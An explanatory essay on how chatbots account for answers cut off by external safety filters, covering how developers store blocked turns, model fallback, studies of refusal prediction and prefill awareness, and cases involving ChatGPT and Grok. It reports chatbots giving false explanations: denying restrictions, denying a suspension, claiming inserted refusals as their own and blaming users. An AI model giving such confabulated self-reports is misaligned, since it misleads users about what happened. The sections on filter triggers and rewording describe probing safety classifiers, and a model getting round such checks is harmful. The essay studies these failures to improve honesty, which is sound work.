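The context after a filter block is identical to the context after an answer that reached its maximum length, so the model will name a filter as the cause equally often in both cases. Suppose that, of 100 answers that break off in the same way, 70 reached the length limit and a filter blocked 30. A model that always names the length limit will be right 70 times. A model that guesses at random, naming the length limit 70% of the time and a filter 30% of the time, will be right about 58 times, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The model can avoid wrong explanations only by saying that it can't tell.

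### One conversation, four treatments

The patient first asked what "K" meant on a lab report, and the model replied that it is the symbol for potassium. The patient then asked what a high reading means. The model had reached the effect on the heartbeat when the classifier stopped it mid-sentence. The table shows four things the application might do with this exchange before the patient asks "Why did you stop?" These cases are inferred from the design, not observed in an experiment.

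| What the application does | What the model can read | Answers the text supports |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the blocked question and answer | The exchange about "K" | "I can't see an answer that I stopped", or an apology for saying too little about "K" |
| Stores a canned message as the model's reply | The exchange about "K", the potassium question, and "Sorry, I can't help with that" | "I declined", followed by a guess at the reason |
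| Leaves the partial answer unfinished | The exchange about "K", the potassium question, and 90 words that break off | "My answer was cut short and I can't see why", or an offer to continue |
| Has a second model complete the answer | The exchange about "K", the potassium question, and a full answer | "My answer looks complete to me" |

After a deletion, the model has no evidence that anyone asked about high potassium, so an honest reply will probably confuse the patient, who remembers asking. An application could instead delete only the answer. The model would then read an unanswered question about potassium followed by "Why did you stop?" It might answer the first question, and the classifier might stop it again.

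The canned message is the most likely of the four to produce a false explanation. The application has stored it in the model's role, so the model reads it as its own earlier refusal. The model is then likely to justify that refusal, perhaps by saying that medical questions need a doctor. That reason had nothing to do with the block, and the patient saw the model start answering. Storing the message "An automated filter stopped this answer" instead would help a great deal, because the model could repeat it and be correct.

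The model can at least tell from the partial answer that something interrupted it. The length is also a clue, because an answer that ran out of room would usually be longer than 90 words. But the operator may have set a low limit, the connection may have failed, or the patient may have pressed a stop button. Offering to continue is reasonable, although in this example continuing leads to the passage on supplement quantities, which the classifier scored highest.

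If a second model has completed the answer, the patient may have seen a pause and a notice about a change of model, but the text in the context has no break. The patient's question about why the model stopped therefore seems mistaken from the text alone. A model that replies "I didn't stop" describes that text correctly but contradicts what the patient saw.

### What developers keep and what they remove

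Anthropic tells developers using its API that when a classifier stops an answer, they must reset the context before continuing, or the refusals will continue. They can remove or rephrase the turn that caused the block, or clear the history. The sample code clears the whole history. In the example, that would also delete the exchange about "K", and the model would receive "Why did you stop?" with nothing before it. Anthropic also tells developers to treat any partial output from a refusal as incomplete and discard it.

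Developers remove blocked turns because leaving them in the history can break the conversation. In *Participant breaks with long messages*, a bug report from the database company MongoDB, a developer describes a chat assistant that returned a filtering error after a very long message. The program kept sending that message as part of the history, which "permanently breaks this chat". The developer suggested cutting down the history, and MongoDB has since marked the bug as fixed. Removing the blocked turn lets the conversation continue, but it also removes the only text from which the model could have worked out what happened.

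On Amazon's service, an application can easily store the canned message as the model's reply. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* gives the example of a guardrail that forbids heavy metal music. When a user asks for a playlist of two heavy metal songs, the service returns "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." This message arrives in the same place as an ordinary answer, with the role "assistant". A program that adds every reply to the history will add this one too, and the model will later read it as its own.

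The developer writes a separate message for cases where the guardrail blocks the model's answer rather than the user's request. AWS's example is "Sorry, the model generated an answer that mentioned heavy metal music." A model that later read this sentence could explain the block fairly well, whereas AWS's example for blocked requests would suggest that the model had declined. Both messages are examples, and the developer can word them in any way.

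To avoid repeated blocks, AWS lets developers mark the newest message as the part to check. The guardrail then skips the unmarked turns, although some filters, such as word filters, may still check them. The old request for heavy metal no longer triggers a block, but the model can still read it and the canned message, so this preserves more of the record than deletion does. AWS's instructions for this interface don't specify whether developers should keep a blocked exchange in the history.

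If the guardrail masks personal details instead of blocking the answer, the service replaces a name with the placeholder {NAME} and returns the same stop reason as for a block. If the application stores the masked version, the model will later read "My name is {NAME}" as something it wrote. If someone asks about the odd wording, the model might reasonably attribute it to an unfinished template.

When a Bedrock guardrail intervenes, Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, replaces the user's input in the history with a canned message. This prevents the same text from making follow-up questions fail too. The default message is "[User input redacted.]" (Strands Agents' *Guardrails*). The toolkit can also overwrite the model's output, but doesn't by default. With these settings, a model asked "Why did you stop?" could tell that someone had removed a message, but not what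 the message was about or who had removed it.

Even this simple replacement can go wrong. A code change submitted to Strands Agents describes a failure in an agent that also used long-term memory. The memory component had added background about the user after the user's message, and the toolkit overwrote whichever message came last, so it erased the background and left the blocked request in place. The proposed fix searches backwards for the last message from the user.

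Google's software for developers keeps a "comprehensive" history of every turn, including empty and invalid outputs, and a "curated" history of only the valid turns. It sends the curated history to the model. An older Google toolkit also had a rewind command that let developers remove the last question and answer (Google).

In an early version of Google's Python code (Google, 2024), what the model saw after a block could depend on whether the reply was streamed. If an ordinary reply came back empty, the software left both the question and the reply out of the curated history. For a streamed reply, it kept any valid pieces of text that had arrived, as long as the stream ended with a stop code. So if a filter blocked the answer about potassium, the model would later see an unfinished answer if the reply had been streamed, and no trace of the exchange if it hadn't. The history also left out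 the stop code, which Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists as "SAFETY" for harmful content and "MAX_TOKENS" for the length limit. The model would therefore have had no direct way to tell whether a filter or the length limit had cut an answer short. The code may have changed since then.

Microsoft explains how developers can detect a block on Azure OpenAI, but its guidance does not appear to cover what to do with the blocked turn afterwards. The application may already have received the offending passage. In the mode that streams text while the filter is still checking it, Microsoft guarantees a signal only within about 1,000 characters of the violation. A program that stores everything it received might keep the passage in the context, where a later check could detect it again.

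### When a second model finishes the answer

Fallback in Anthropic's API works differently depending on whether the application streams. If it does, the second model receives the text the first model had already written and continues from there, according to Anthropic. In the example, Fable 5 would write the 90 words ending with the heartbeat, and an Opus model would go on to explain when to call a doctor. The second model receives only the text, not the first model's written reasoning or tool calls.

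Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial answer and the second model starts again from the patient's question. The same happens when a developer writes their own retry code and sends the original request to another model. In both cases, the second model writes the whole answer that the patient gets. The first attempt still appears in the usage record that the developer receives.

On the next turn, the application sends the conversation back to the API. Anthropic tells developers to keep the text from both before and after the handover, but to drop the reasoning from before it. The history therefore shows the model a single answer, although two models may have written it. The missing reasoning would probably do little to help the model explain the block, because a separate classifier made that decision and the first model's reasoning never contained the basis for it.

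If the user asks "Why did you stop?" after a fallback, the question will probably go to the second model, which no filter interrupted. For about an hour after the fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, provided those requests also allow fallback. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably block again.

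To route later messages, the API stores a hash (a short fingerprint of the conversation's earlier text) with the name of the model that answered. Anthropic warns that the API may still try the original model again at any time. If the patient comes back after lunch, the first model may get the next question. It would read an answer partly written by another model, and the classifier might block it again because the original question is still in the conversation. Editing an earlier message would presumably change the hash, which could also send the conversation back to the first model.

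An AI agent can hand part of its work to another model, a *subagent*, and read only the result. Anthropic warns that the fallback setting does not carry over to calls made while a tool is running, so developers must set it for each subagent. If they forget and a classifier blocks the subagent before it writes anything, the API returns a successful response with no text. A carelessly written program might pass that empty result to the main model, which could then report that the subagent found nothing.

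### Does the model learn about the handover?

The API marks the handover for the developer by inserting a small block of data into the answer where one model takes over from another. The block names both models and the policy area that caused the refusal. If the model could read this block, it could answer the patient almost perfectly by saying that a biology classifier stopped one model and another model finished the answer.

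Anthropic does not say whether the model can read the marker. Developers have to return the marker exactly where it appeared, because the API uses its position to check the reasoning around it. That suggests a technical purpose, but it doesn't rule out the model seeing the marker. Anthropic also offers software that handles fallback on the developer's side. This software removes its own markers before sending later requests, so they cannot reach the model on later turns.

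When the API sends a later turn straight to the second model, it adds no new marker, because no model declined that turn. The developer can still identify the model from the response's "model" field and the usage record, and an older marker may remain in the history if the developer kept it. People testing Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, and testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. A model that read only the answers would also lack this information.

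In its own apps, Anthropic gives at least one fallback model, Opus 5, a general warning in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation. The prompt says that the user may have selected a Fable model and that safeguards may have redirected the query. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's Indonesian-language page for this prompt, includes a passage that Opus 5 can quote if the user has questions. The passage, taken from the company's announcement, explains that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. The prompt also says that users can switch models during a conversation, so earlier messages from a different model may be accurate.

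With this notice, Opus 5 can tell the patient that a safeguard may have moved the question from Fable to Opus, which is a much better answer than "I didn't stop." But the notice has the same wording whether or not a fallback has happened, so Opus 5 can't learn from it what happened in this conversation. The notice also names only Fable models, so when a biology request falls back from Opus 5.5, it would lead the model to the wrong explanation.

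The model may also receive notices that the public cannot see. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that its published prompt no longer mentions. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to unpublished blocks that the app adds for particular features. This self-report is weaker evidence than the text of the blocks would be, but it is a good reason not to treat the published prompts as everything the model reads.

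Anthropic can also tell the model about a classifier's result during a conversation. In the prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the company says it may send the model a reminder or warning when a classifier fires, and lists types such as "cyber_warning" (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), on the Korean-language site, has the same list). The prompts do not link these reminders to fallback. They also warn the model that users can type text inside tags and pretend it came from Anthropic. If Anthropic announced a block this way, the model would have to tell whether the announcement was real before relying on it to answer the patient.

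## Can a model explain a block it did not make?

A good answer to the patient's "Why did you stop?" could draw on three abilities. A model that can predict its own refusals could say whether it would have declined the question about potassium. If it knew the external filter's rules, it could say whether the question was likely to break one. It might also be able to work out afterwards, from the conversation, why this answer ended. These abilities are separate, so a model that predicts its own refusals well may still know nothing about the filter.

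### Predicting its own refusals

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested four models on 300 requests about ten sensitive topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm. The requests ranged from plainly educational to plainly harmful. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context, without its prediction, and an automated classifier labeled its response as a refusal or an answer. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

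Each request came in three wordings, which makes 900 tests per model. Four models would produce 3,600 data points, but the paper reports 3,754 and does not explain the difference.

| Model | Correct predictions | d′ | Correct when confidence was 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | 76.3% |

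The measure d′ ("d prime") comes from signal detection theory. It describes how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, separately from any general leaning towards one answer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of the model's actual refusals that it had predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of the requests it answered for which it had predicted a refusal. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 95 per cent becomes about 1.645 and 5 per cent becomes about −1.645. For a model with a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, d′ is the difference between the two z values, 1.645 − (−1.645), or about 3.29. A model that guessed would have equal rates and a d′ of 0.

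Llama's d′ is also 3.29, yet it made the most wrong predictions. This can happen when a model predicts refusal too readily. Suppose a model correctly predicts 99.5 per cent of its refusals but also predicts refusal for 24 per cent of the requests it answers. Its d′ is almost the same, at 3.28, but if it refuses 300 of 900 requests, only 84 per cent of its predictions are correct, compared with 95 per cent for the balanced model. Llama also leaned towards predicting refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so to a lesser degree, predicting 60 refusals that did not happen and failing to predict only three that did. A model with this tendency might readily accept a canned refusal as its own.

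Each of the four models did worse on requests that it refused in some wordings and answered in others, where accuracy fell to between 56 and 79 per cent. GPT-5.2's d′ was 1.78 on requests it reliably answered and 0.51 on requests it usually answered.

Part of this drop is unavoidable. With three wordings, a boundary request is one the model refused once or twice, so a model that made the same prediction for all three could be right at most two-thirds of the time. Both Claude models did better than that. Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused about half the time, and concluded that behaviour is rarely ambiguous. The study's design probably explains much of this scarcity, because three wordings can't produce a refusal rate between 40 and 60 per cent.

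Accuracy also varied by subject. The Claude models predicted their own behaviour almost perfectly on hate speech, but weapons questions were among the hardest for every model. Gondil suggests this is because legitimate questions about history or chemistry overlap with harmful ones. Biology has the same overlap, although it was not one of the ten topics.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 56.8 per cent, because it often declined part of a request and helped with the rest. Llama's accuracy barely changed. Still, under the main definition, a recent model that is fully confident it would answer an ordinary medical question is very probably right.

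### Why this does not extend to filters

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and correctly predicts which 700 it will answer and which 300 it will refuse. An external filter blocks 35 of the 700 answers. The model correctly predicted its own response to those 35 requests, but any assurance it gave those users that they would get an answer was wrong.

The model would predict none of the filter's 35 blocks, but 95 per cent of its promises of an answer (665 out of 700) would still come true. That high rate would not show that it can predict what the whole system will do. If 30 of the 35 blocks fell among 40 biology questions, three-quarters of its promises to people asking about biology would be false. Better self-prediction would not help, because the model's predictions about itself are already perfect.

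Gondil's study could not have revealed this problem. Its four response categories run from full refusal to full compliance, and none covers cases where the model agreed to answer but another component blocked the answer.

The model would need information about the filter to predict the 35 blocks. Some of it is public, for instance on Anthropic's help page about Fable 5's blocks. A model that had read this page could tell the patient that a question about potassium touches on biology, so a filter might have stopped the answer. It could not predict whether the filter would block the answer.

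A description of the filter's policy is a poor guide to which questions it will block. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" soon after its launch triggered a switch to a less capable model. By the time the article appeared, the same question received a normal answer. Few people who had read that Anthropic wanted to prevent bioweapons would have predicted the switch. Even a model that had learned the filter's exact behaviour on the day of the test would have been wrong about this question within days.

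Anthropic's newest filter design uses a probe that reads the model's own activations, but the probe's score and the threshold sit outside the model. A model that could report on those activations might also be able to report what the probe detects. That would not fully explain a block, because the same activations could lead to a block one day and not the next if Anthropic moved the threshold.

Lindsey (2026), in the Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out criteria for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must also depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description, and the connection must run inside the model, not through text it has already written. A filter's decision is not an internal state of the model, so even perfect introspection would not enable the model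 to report it.

### Accounting for a reply the model did not write

Introspection could still help with the narrower task of recognising that the model did not write a stored canned refusal. A model that recognised this could at least avoid inventing reasons for the refusal.

Researchers can test for this ability by *prefilling*, which means placing text in a model's reply before the model continues it. In one of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced each model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

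Lindsey then added the activation pattern that represents "bread" to the model's processing of the part of the sentence before that word. The model often replied that it had meant the word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In the "bread" example, it abandoned its strange explanation partway through, but in another example the explanation was confident. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have this effect, nor did adding the right pattern after the reply.

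This suggests the model compares the reply with internal traces of what it was about to say. In the patient's case, a model that rereads the potassium question may begin to form a helpful answer and then encounter the words "Sorry, I can't help with that." In principle, it could detect the conflict. But a polite refusal of a medical question is much less odd than "bread" after an unrelated sentence, and Lindsey warns that failures of introspection "remain the norm" in these models. The experiment also shows that a model can easily give a false explanation once it treats the words as its own.

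Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a situation closer to the one after a block. They wrote more than 1,500 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice, either as part of the model's reasoning, as about the first 25 words of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

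Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of the inserted passages, depending on the type, and never denied writing its own text. The 9 per cent figure appears to be for complete earlier replies, since the model detected at least 28 per cent of each of the other two types. Applications store canned messages as complete earlier replies, so the model may often fail to recognise that it did not write them.

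The models also changed course without mentioning the insertion. After a false earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28 per cent of cases while still identifying the inserted text as its own. Similarly, if a patient repeated a question after a canned refusal, the model might answer it fully and, when asked about the refusal, explain why it had changed its mind.

Detection varied greatly with how the researchers asked. With stronger prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95 per cent of the altered reasoning. Warning models in advance that someone might have inserted text also raised detection, but it made them misidentify more of their own text as inserted. If a pharmacy gave its assistant such a warning, the assistant might attribute its own refusals to a filter.

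Some of the cues had little to do with authorship. In a test with transcripts of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to identify work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled almost everything in the same test as not its own, including most of its own successes. Hidden formatting tags that a testing tool had added by accident also changed the results. A canned message might stand out because of its wording or formatting, but a short, ordinary refusal gives a model few such cues.

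In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in a conversation and asked 14 models questions about it. Opus 4.6 was the best at rating how likely a turn was to have come from elsewhere. Given one replaced turn and one original, it rated the replaced one as more suspicious about 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever objected to the replaced text, and they did so rarely.

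None of these experiments included a safety filter or asked a model to explain a block. They suggest only that a model may sometimes suspect that it did not write an earlier refusal, especially if someone asks. Even then, it would not know who had put the refusal there or why.

### When the model blames the user

A model with no record of what happened could also conclude that the user is mistaken. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) offers a limited analogy. Ou asked open models for a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone, while adding the activation pattern they form when they are about to write about another, such as a quark. The models wrote about the quark. When Ou made them repeat the request word for word, they usually wrote that the user had asked for a quark.

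Naming the real topic in the prompt hardly helped. Only about 3 per cent of the answers then kept to that topic alone. Ou examined the written reasoning of one model with 7 billion parameters. When the prompt named the real topic, 46 per cent of the reasoning texts attributed the conflict to the user supposedly changing their mind or making a mistake. Across all three kinds of warning, the figure was 29 per cent. Most of the other texts kept to the wrong topic without any such explanation.

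The study has one author, and it tested only models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, which may not represent the largest commercial systems. More seriously, Ou altered the model's internal processing, while a filter stops or replaces text and leaves that processing alone. When Ou put the wrong topic into the prompt as ordinary text, the same kind of warning did correct the model. A patient who says "I asked about potassium, and you started to answer" may therefore correct the model more effectively than Ou's warnings did when its processing had been altered.

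According to Ou, these results differ from Lindsey's because Lindsey's models had a clean record of the input to compare with the foreign word, while Ou had overwritten the models' representation of the request, leaving them nothing to compare. If an application deletes a blocked exchange, the model likewise has nothing to compare with what the patient says. The reply "You may be thinking of another conversation" would then be false but consistent with everything the model can read.

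### What deployed chatbots have said

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that an error message appeared and the chat ended. ChatGPT wrote that it had no restrictions on specific names, except in cases that met certain privacy or copyright criteria.

The block almost certainly came from outside the model. Willison (2024) noted that it affected only OpenAI's consumer apps, while programs that used the API could produce the name. According to ZME Science, OpenAI then told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". The chatbot's denial was misleading at best, because the app did restrict a specific name.

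NDTV reported a very different answer. A user disguised the name as "d@vid m@yer" and asked why ChatGPT could not write it. ChatGPT replied that the name "closely matches a sensitive or flagged entity", perhaps a public figure or a brand, and that such safeguards protect privacy and prevent misuse. It presented the block as a deliberate safeguard, but OpenAI later called it a mistake. OpenAI also used the word "flagged", which makes the reply look like inside knowledge despite this difference.

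The user's question already implied that ChatGPT could not write the name, so the model only had to supply a plausible reason. By Lindsey's criteria, the part about flagging was accurate, but there is no sign that it depended on the real cause. The model would probably have written much the same thing if the app had failed for some other reason.

ChatGPT also broke off at several other names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom it had earlier made up damaging claims. According to Willison, many of the people whose names were blocked had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. OpenAI probably blocked Hood's name on purpose and Mayer's by accident, and the model had no way to distinguish the two cases.

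Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, gave an even wider range of reasons in August 2025, after X briefly suspended its account. The chatbot was again explaining something that another system had done, though this was an account suspension rather than a filtered answer. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) lists explanations that Grok gave users, including its statements about Gaza, technical bugs, X's rules on hateful conduct and user reports of wrong answers. Grok also wrote that "Musk and xAI are censoring me". Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason.

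X gave no official explanation, so nobody outside the company can say which of Grok's reasons was right, if any. Gizmodo quotes one reply in which Grok denied the suspension, called itself "fully operational and unsuspended on X" and dismissed the story as probable misinformation. The account must have been working for Grok to post this, but Grok was clearly wrong to conclude that it had not been suspended. A model makes a similar mistake when it replies "I didn't stop" because the answer in its context looks complete.

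A model's explanation of its own behaviour can combine information it could read with claims it had no way to check. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When users asked why, it answered that its "creators at xAI" had told it to address the subject, BOOM reports. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. If that modification was in Grok's standing instructions, the model could read it and was right that someone had given it an instruction. It could not see who had written the instruction or whether xAI had approved it. When the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have changed its instructions, Grok guessed that Musk was the most likely person.

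Two months later, Grok produced antisemitic comments. xAI traced the problem to an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot and independent of the language model. Grok may have read text that the code supplied, but it could not have examined the code from within a conversation.

Chatbots also make claims about what their developers will do next. In January 2026, news outlets reported that Grok had "admitted" to lapses that let users make sexualised images of real women, and that the problem was being fixed. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objected that a reply from Grok is not evidence of what xAI thinks or is doing. Five days later, Wired reporters found that Grok was still producing such images every few seconds. A chatbot's claim that a filter will soon be less strict deserves the same doubt, unless the chatbot's context contains a statement from the developer.

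These cases show that widely used chatbots have given several kinds of false explanation, and that a chatbot can give one user a reason for a block and tell another that nothing happened. The cases reached the press because they were strange or embarrassing, so they are not evidence of how often chatbots explain blocks wrongly.

### An error or a lie?

A person lies, in the ordinary sense, by saying something they believe is false in order to mislead someone. Calling a model's wrong explanation of a filter block a "lie" is therefore likely to mislead, because it implies that the model knew the true reason and hid it. A user who believes this may press for a confession, and a model that readily supplies reasons may well produce one. Willison argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that the public needs a blunt warning more than a debate about words, and that "lie" gets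 the message across. That may be right as general advice on chatbots, even though the word doesn't suit filter blocks.

Whether a false explanation is an error rather than a deception depends largely on what the model can see in its context. If a model sees only a canned refusal and tells a patient that medical questions need a doctor, it has misread the conversation and made up a reason for the refusal. It has given the patient false information, but it did not conceal the true explanation, because it had none.

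If the pharmacy instead told the model that a filter had stopped the answer and instructed it to present the block as its own decision, the reply would be deceptive. The pharmacy would be responsible for that deception whether or not language models have beliefs. An operator is also partly responsible for errors it could easily foresee, such as those that arise when it stores canned refusals as the model's own words and then lets the model explain them.

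A simple experiment could separate many of these cases. A researcher would ask the model the same question about the same blocked answer twice, once with an accurate notice of the block in the context and once without. If the model falsely claimed that it had chosen to stop, but only when the notice was absent, missing information was probably the cause. If it made the same claim with the notice present, the researcher would have to look for another cause, such as an instruction to hide the filter or a habit from training.

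### What an accurate answer could say

A model that cannot see why its answer was interrupted can still describe what it does see. If the answer about potassium breaks off in its context, it might write: "My last message stops in the middle of a sentence. I can't see why. It could have been a length limit, a connection problem or an automated filter. Did you see a notice on your screen?" The question is useful because the patient may have seen a canned message or the name of another model, neither of which entered the context. The notice may be wrong, as the one in Kagi's assistant perhaps was, but it still gives the model more information than it had.

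The model could add that it sees no reason to decline the question. Gondil's results suggest that such a statement would usually be correct for a clear request like this one. The model should not say that the filter made a mistake, because it has no information about what the filter's policy was meant to allow. It also should not promise that a second attempt will work.

If the context contains a canned refusal, the model could say that the conversation shows a refusal under its name, that it would normally answer such a question, and that it can't tell whether other software inserted the message. If the application has deleted the exchange, the model could say, "I can't see an earlier question about potassium in this conversation, but the app may have removed it." Unlike "You didn't ask me that," this reply allows that the patient may remember correctly.

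A model that says "I can't see why the answer was blocked" is accurate only when the cause is hidden from it. If the context includes a reliable notice that a biology filter stopped the answer, that statement is a false self-report, and the model should pass on what the notice says.

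## How do users work out the hidden rules, and how reliable are their conclusions?

A patient who gets no useful explanation from the assistant might take out the word "toxic" and ask about potassium again, send the same question twice, try another chatbot, or ask on a forum whether others have had the problem. When a filter reacts the same way every time, users are fairly good at finding the text that triggers it, but much worse at working out why the company blocks that text. When the filter's reaction varies, they can easily get the trigger wrong too.

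### The names ChatGPT would not write

The block on "David Mayer" in late 2024 was unusually easy to study. According to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, ChatGPT gave an error whenever the name appeared in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation. Roundabout ways of asking for the name failed too. 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Users shared their results, and the list soon grew to six names, including Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

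Anyone could repeat these tests and get the same error, so the results were not due to chance. Willison reported that OpenAI's API was unaffected, which helped show that the block was in the app.

Users had far less success in explaining why the names were on the list. Neowin's *OpenAI finally reveals why ChatGPT won't say "David Mayer"* reports that some suspected the block protected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, who dismissed the idea. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* lists two other theories: that somebody had used the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law, and that a Chechen member of Islamic State had used the name as an alias.

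Participants in a LessWrong thread, *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, considered another possible cause, a "glitch token", which is a piece of text that a model handles badly, apparently because it saw too little of it in training. One participant objected that glitch tokens had never produced this error and that "David Mayer" is common on the internet. The thread also includes a test of the alias theory. ChatGPT used the Chechen man's real name without trouble, and the error appeared only after a question about his aliases. A company that wanted to block information about him would presumably have blocked his real name too.

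Tests like these could weaken a theory, but no outside test could confirm one. OpenAI itself first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and only later called the Mayer block a mistake. Anyone who took the first statement as support for the privacy theory was probably wrong about Mayer.

ChatGPT then began to answer questions about Mayer, but Entrepreneur found that the other five names still produced an error. Texas Standard reported that OpenAI had not explained those blocks.

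Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* found possible reasons why some of the names were blocked. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT delete his data. Nobody seemed to know why Faber's name was blocked, and the article called the existing explanations speculation. Benj Edwards, who had covered the story for Ars Technica, objected in a comment on the article. He wrote that the cause was known to be a hard-coded filter that dated from April 2023, after Hood's defamation settlement.

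A fixed list of names explains what made ChatGPT stop and fits everything users observed, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI added each name. A user who saw that several people on the list had complained about ChatGPT might reasonably have concluded that Mayer had too, but OpenAI's later statement suggests otherwise.

### A filter that reacted to "hello"

Users often look for the trigger in their own words, although the filter may check much more than that. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported such a case in June 2026, just after Claude Fable 5 came out. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes his complaint that the classifier switched him to Opus 4.8 "on the first turn of essentially every session on my account".

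Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) reports that the classifier reacted to a bare "hello" in six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that the classifier was scoring the text that Claude Code sends with every request, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and the names of any data servers the user has connected. One of his servers had "Global_Burden_of_Disease" in its name, which a biology classifier could plausibly associate with epidemiology.

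Six blocks on a greeting make it very unlikely that the greeting was the cause, but they are weaker evidence of which other text was responsible. Claude Code sends much the same standing instructions for its other users, so if those alone had triggered the classifier, most people would have had the same trouble. The server names are a more likely cause, but something else in Famulare's account or set-up could also have caused the blocks. Alternating sessions with the servers connected and disconnected would help to identify the cause. Hyrax, which sells automated code review and has a commercial interest in such problems, mentions no such comparison.

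Other users tried to work out which words triggered the classifier. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without handing over to a less capable model. The filter was deliberately blocking most biology questions, so a question about another protein might well have had the same result, and a user could not safely conclude that "prion" was a forbidden word.

Users also learn little from a block about what Anthropic considers dangerous, because Anthropic deliberately includes a safety margin to catch requests that are probably harmless. A user who assumes that every blocked request is against policy will think the policy is stricter than it is. Users can't assume that whatever gets through is allowed either, since Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content.

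### Why one success proves little

If the patient deletes "toxic" from the potassium question and gets an answer, they may wrongly conclude that the word caused the block. The filter might block half of all attempts at this question, whatever the wording. This could happen if it scores the model's answer, which varies from one attempt to the next. The edited question would then have a 50 per cent chance of getting through even if the edit had no effect.

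Five successes in five attempts are much better evidence. The chance of that happening by luck is:

(1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3 per cent

That figure assumes the patient chose one edit in advance and tested only that one. Most people try one wording after another, which makes it more likely that one will seem to work by chance. The table shows what happens when none of the edits has any effect.

| Passes in a row | Chance that one useless edit achieves this | Chance that at least one of ten useless edits does |
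|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 74% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

A patient who tries new wordings until one works, and then stops, can always credit the last edit. Sharing results can make this worse. Suppose half of all attempts get through whatever the wording. If 1,000 people each delete a word and try once, about 500 will succeed and have a tip to post, while the other 500 will have much less reason to write anything. Forum readers may then see many confirmations of an edit that does nothing.

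A better test includes the original wording. The patient could alternate between the original and the edited question, sending each five times and starting a new conversation every time so that earlier blocked text cannot affect the result. Suppose the filter blocks the original all five times and passes the edited version all five times. There are 252 ways to distribute five passes among ten attempts, and only one gives every pass to the edited version. If the wording made no difference, the chance of this result would therefore be 1 in 252, or 0.4 per cent. The patient can calculate this without knowing how often the filter blocks the question.

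Even a result this clear shows only that the edit mattered. Deleting "toxic" also makes the question shorter and may lead the model to write a different answer, and either change could have lowered the score.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, show that a single attempt can mislead. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by now an old model, to repeat the text of Wikipedia pages. It had not refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in their regular checks, but when they repeated the request 100 times, it refused 75 times. A user who tried once would have had a one in four chance of seeing no refusal.

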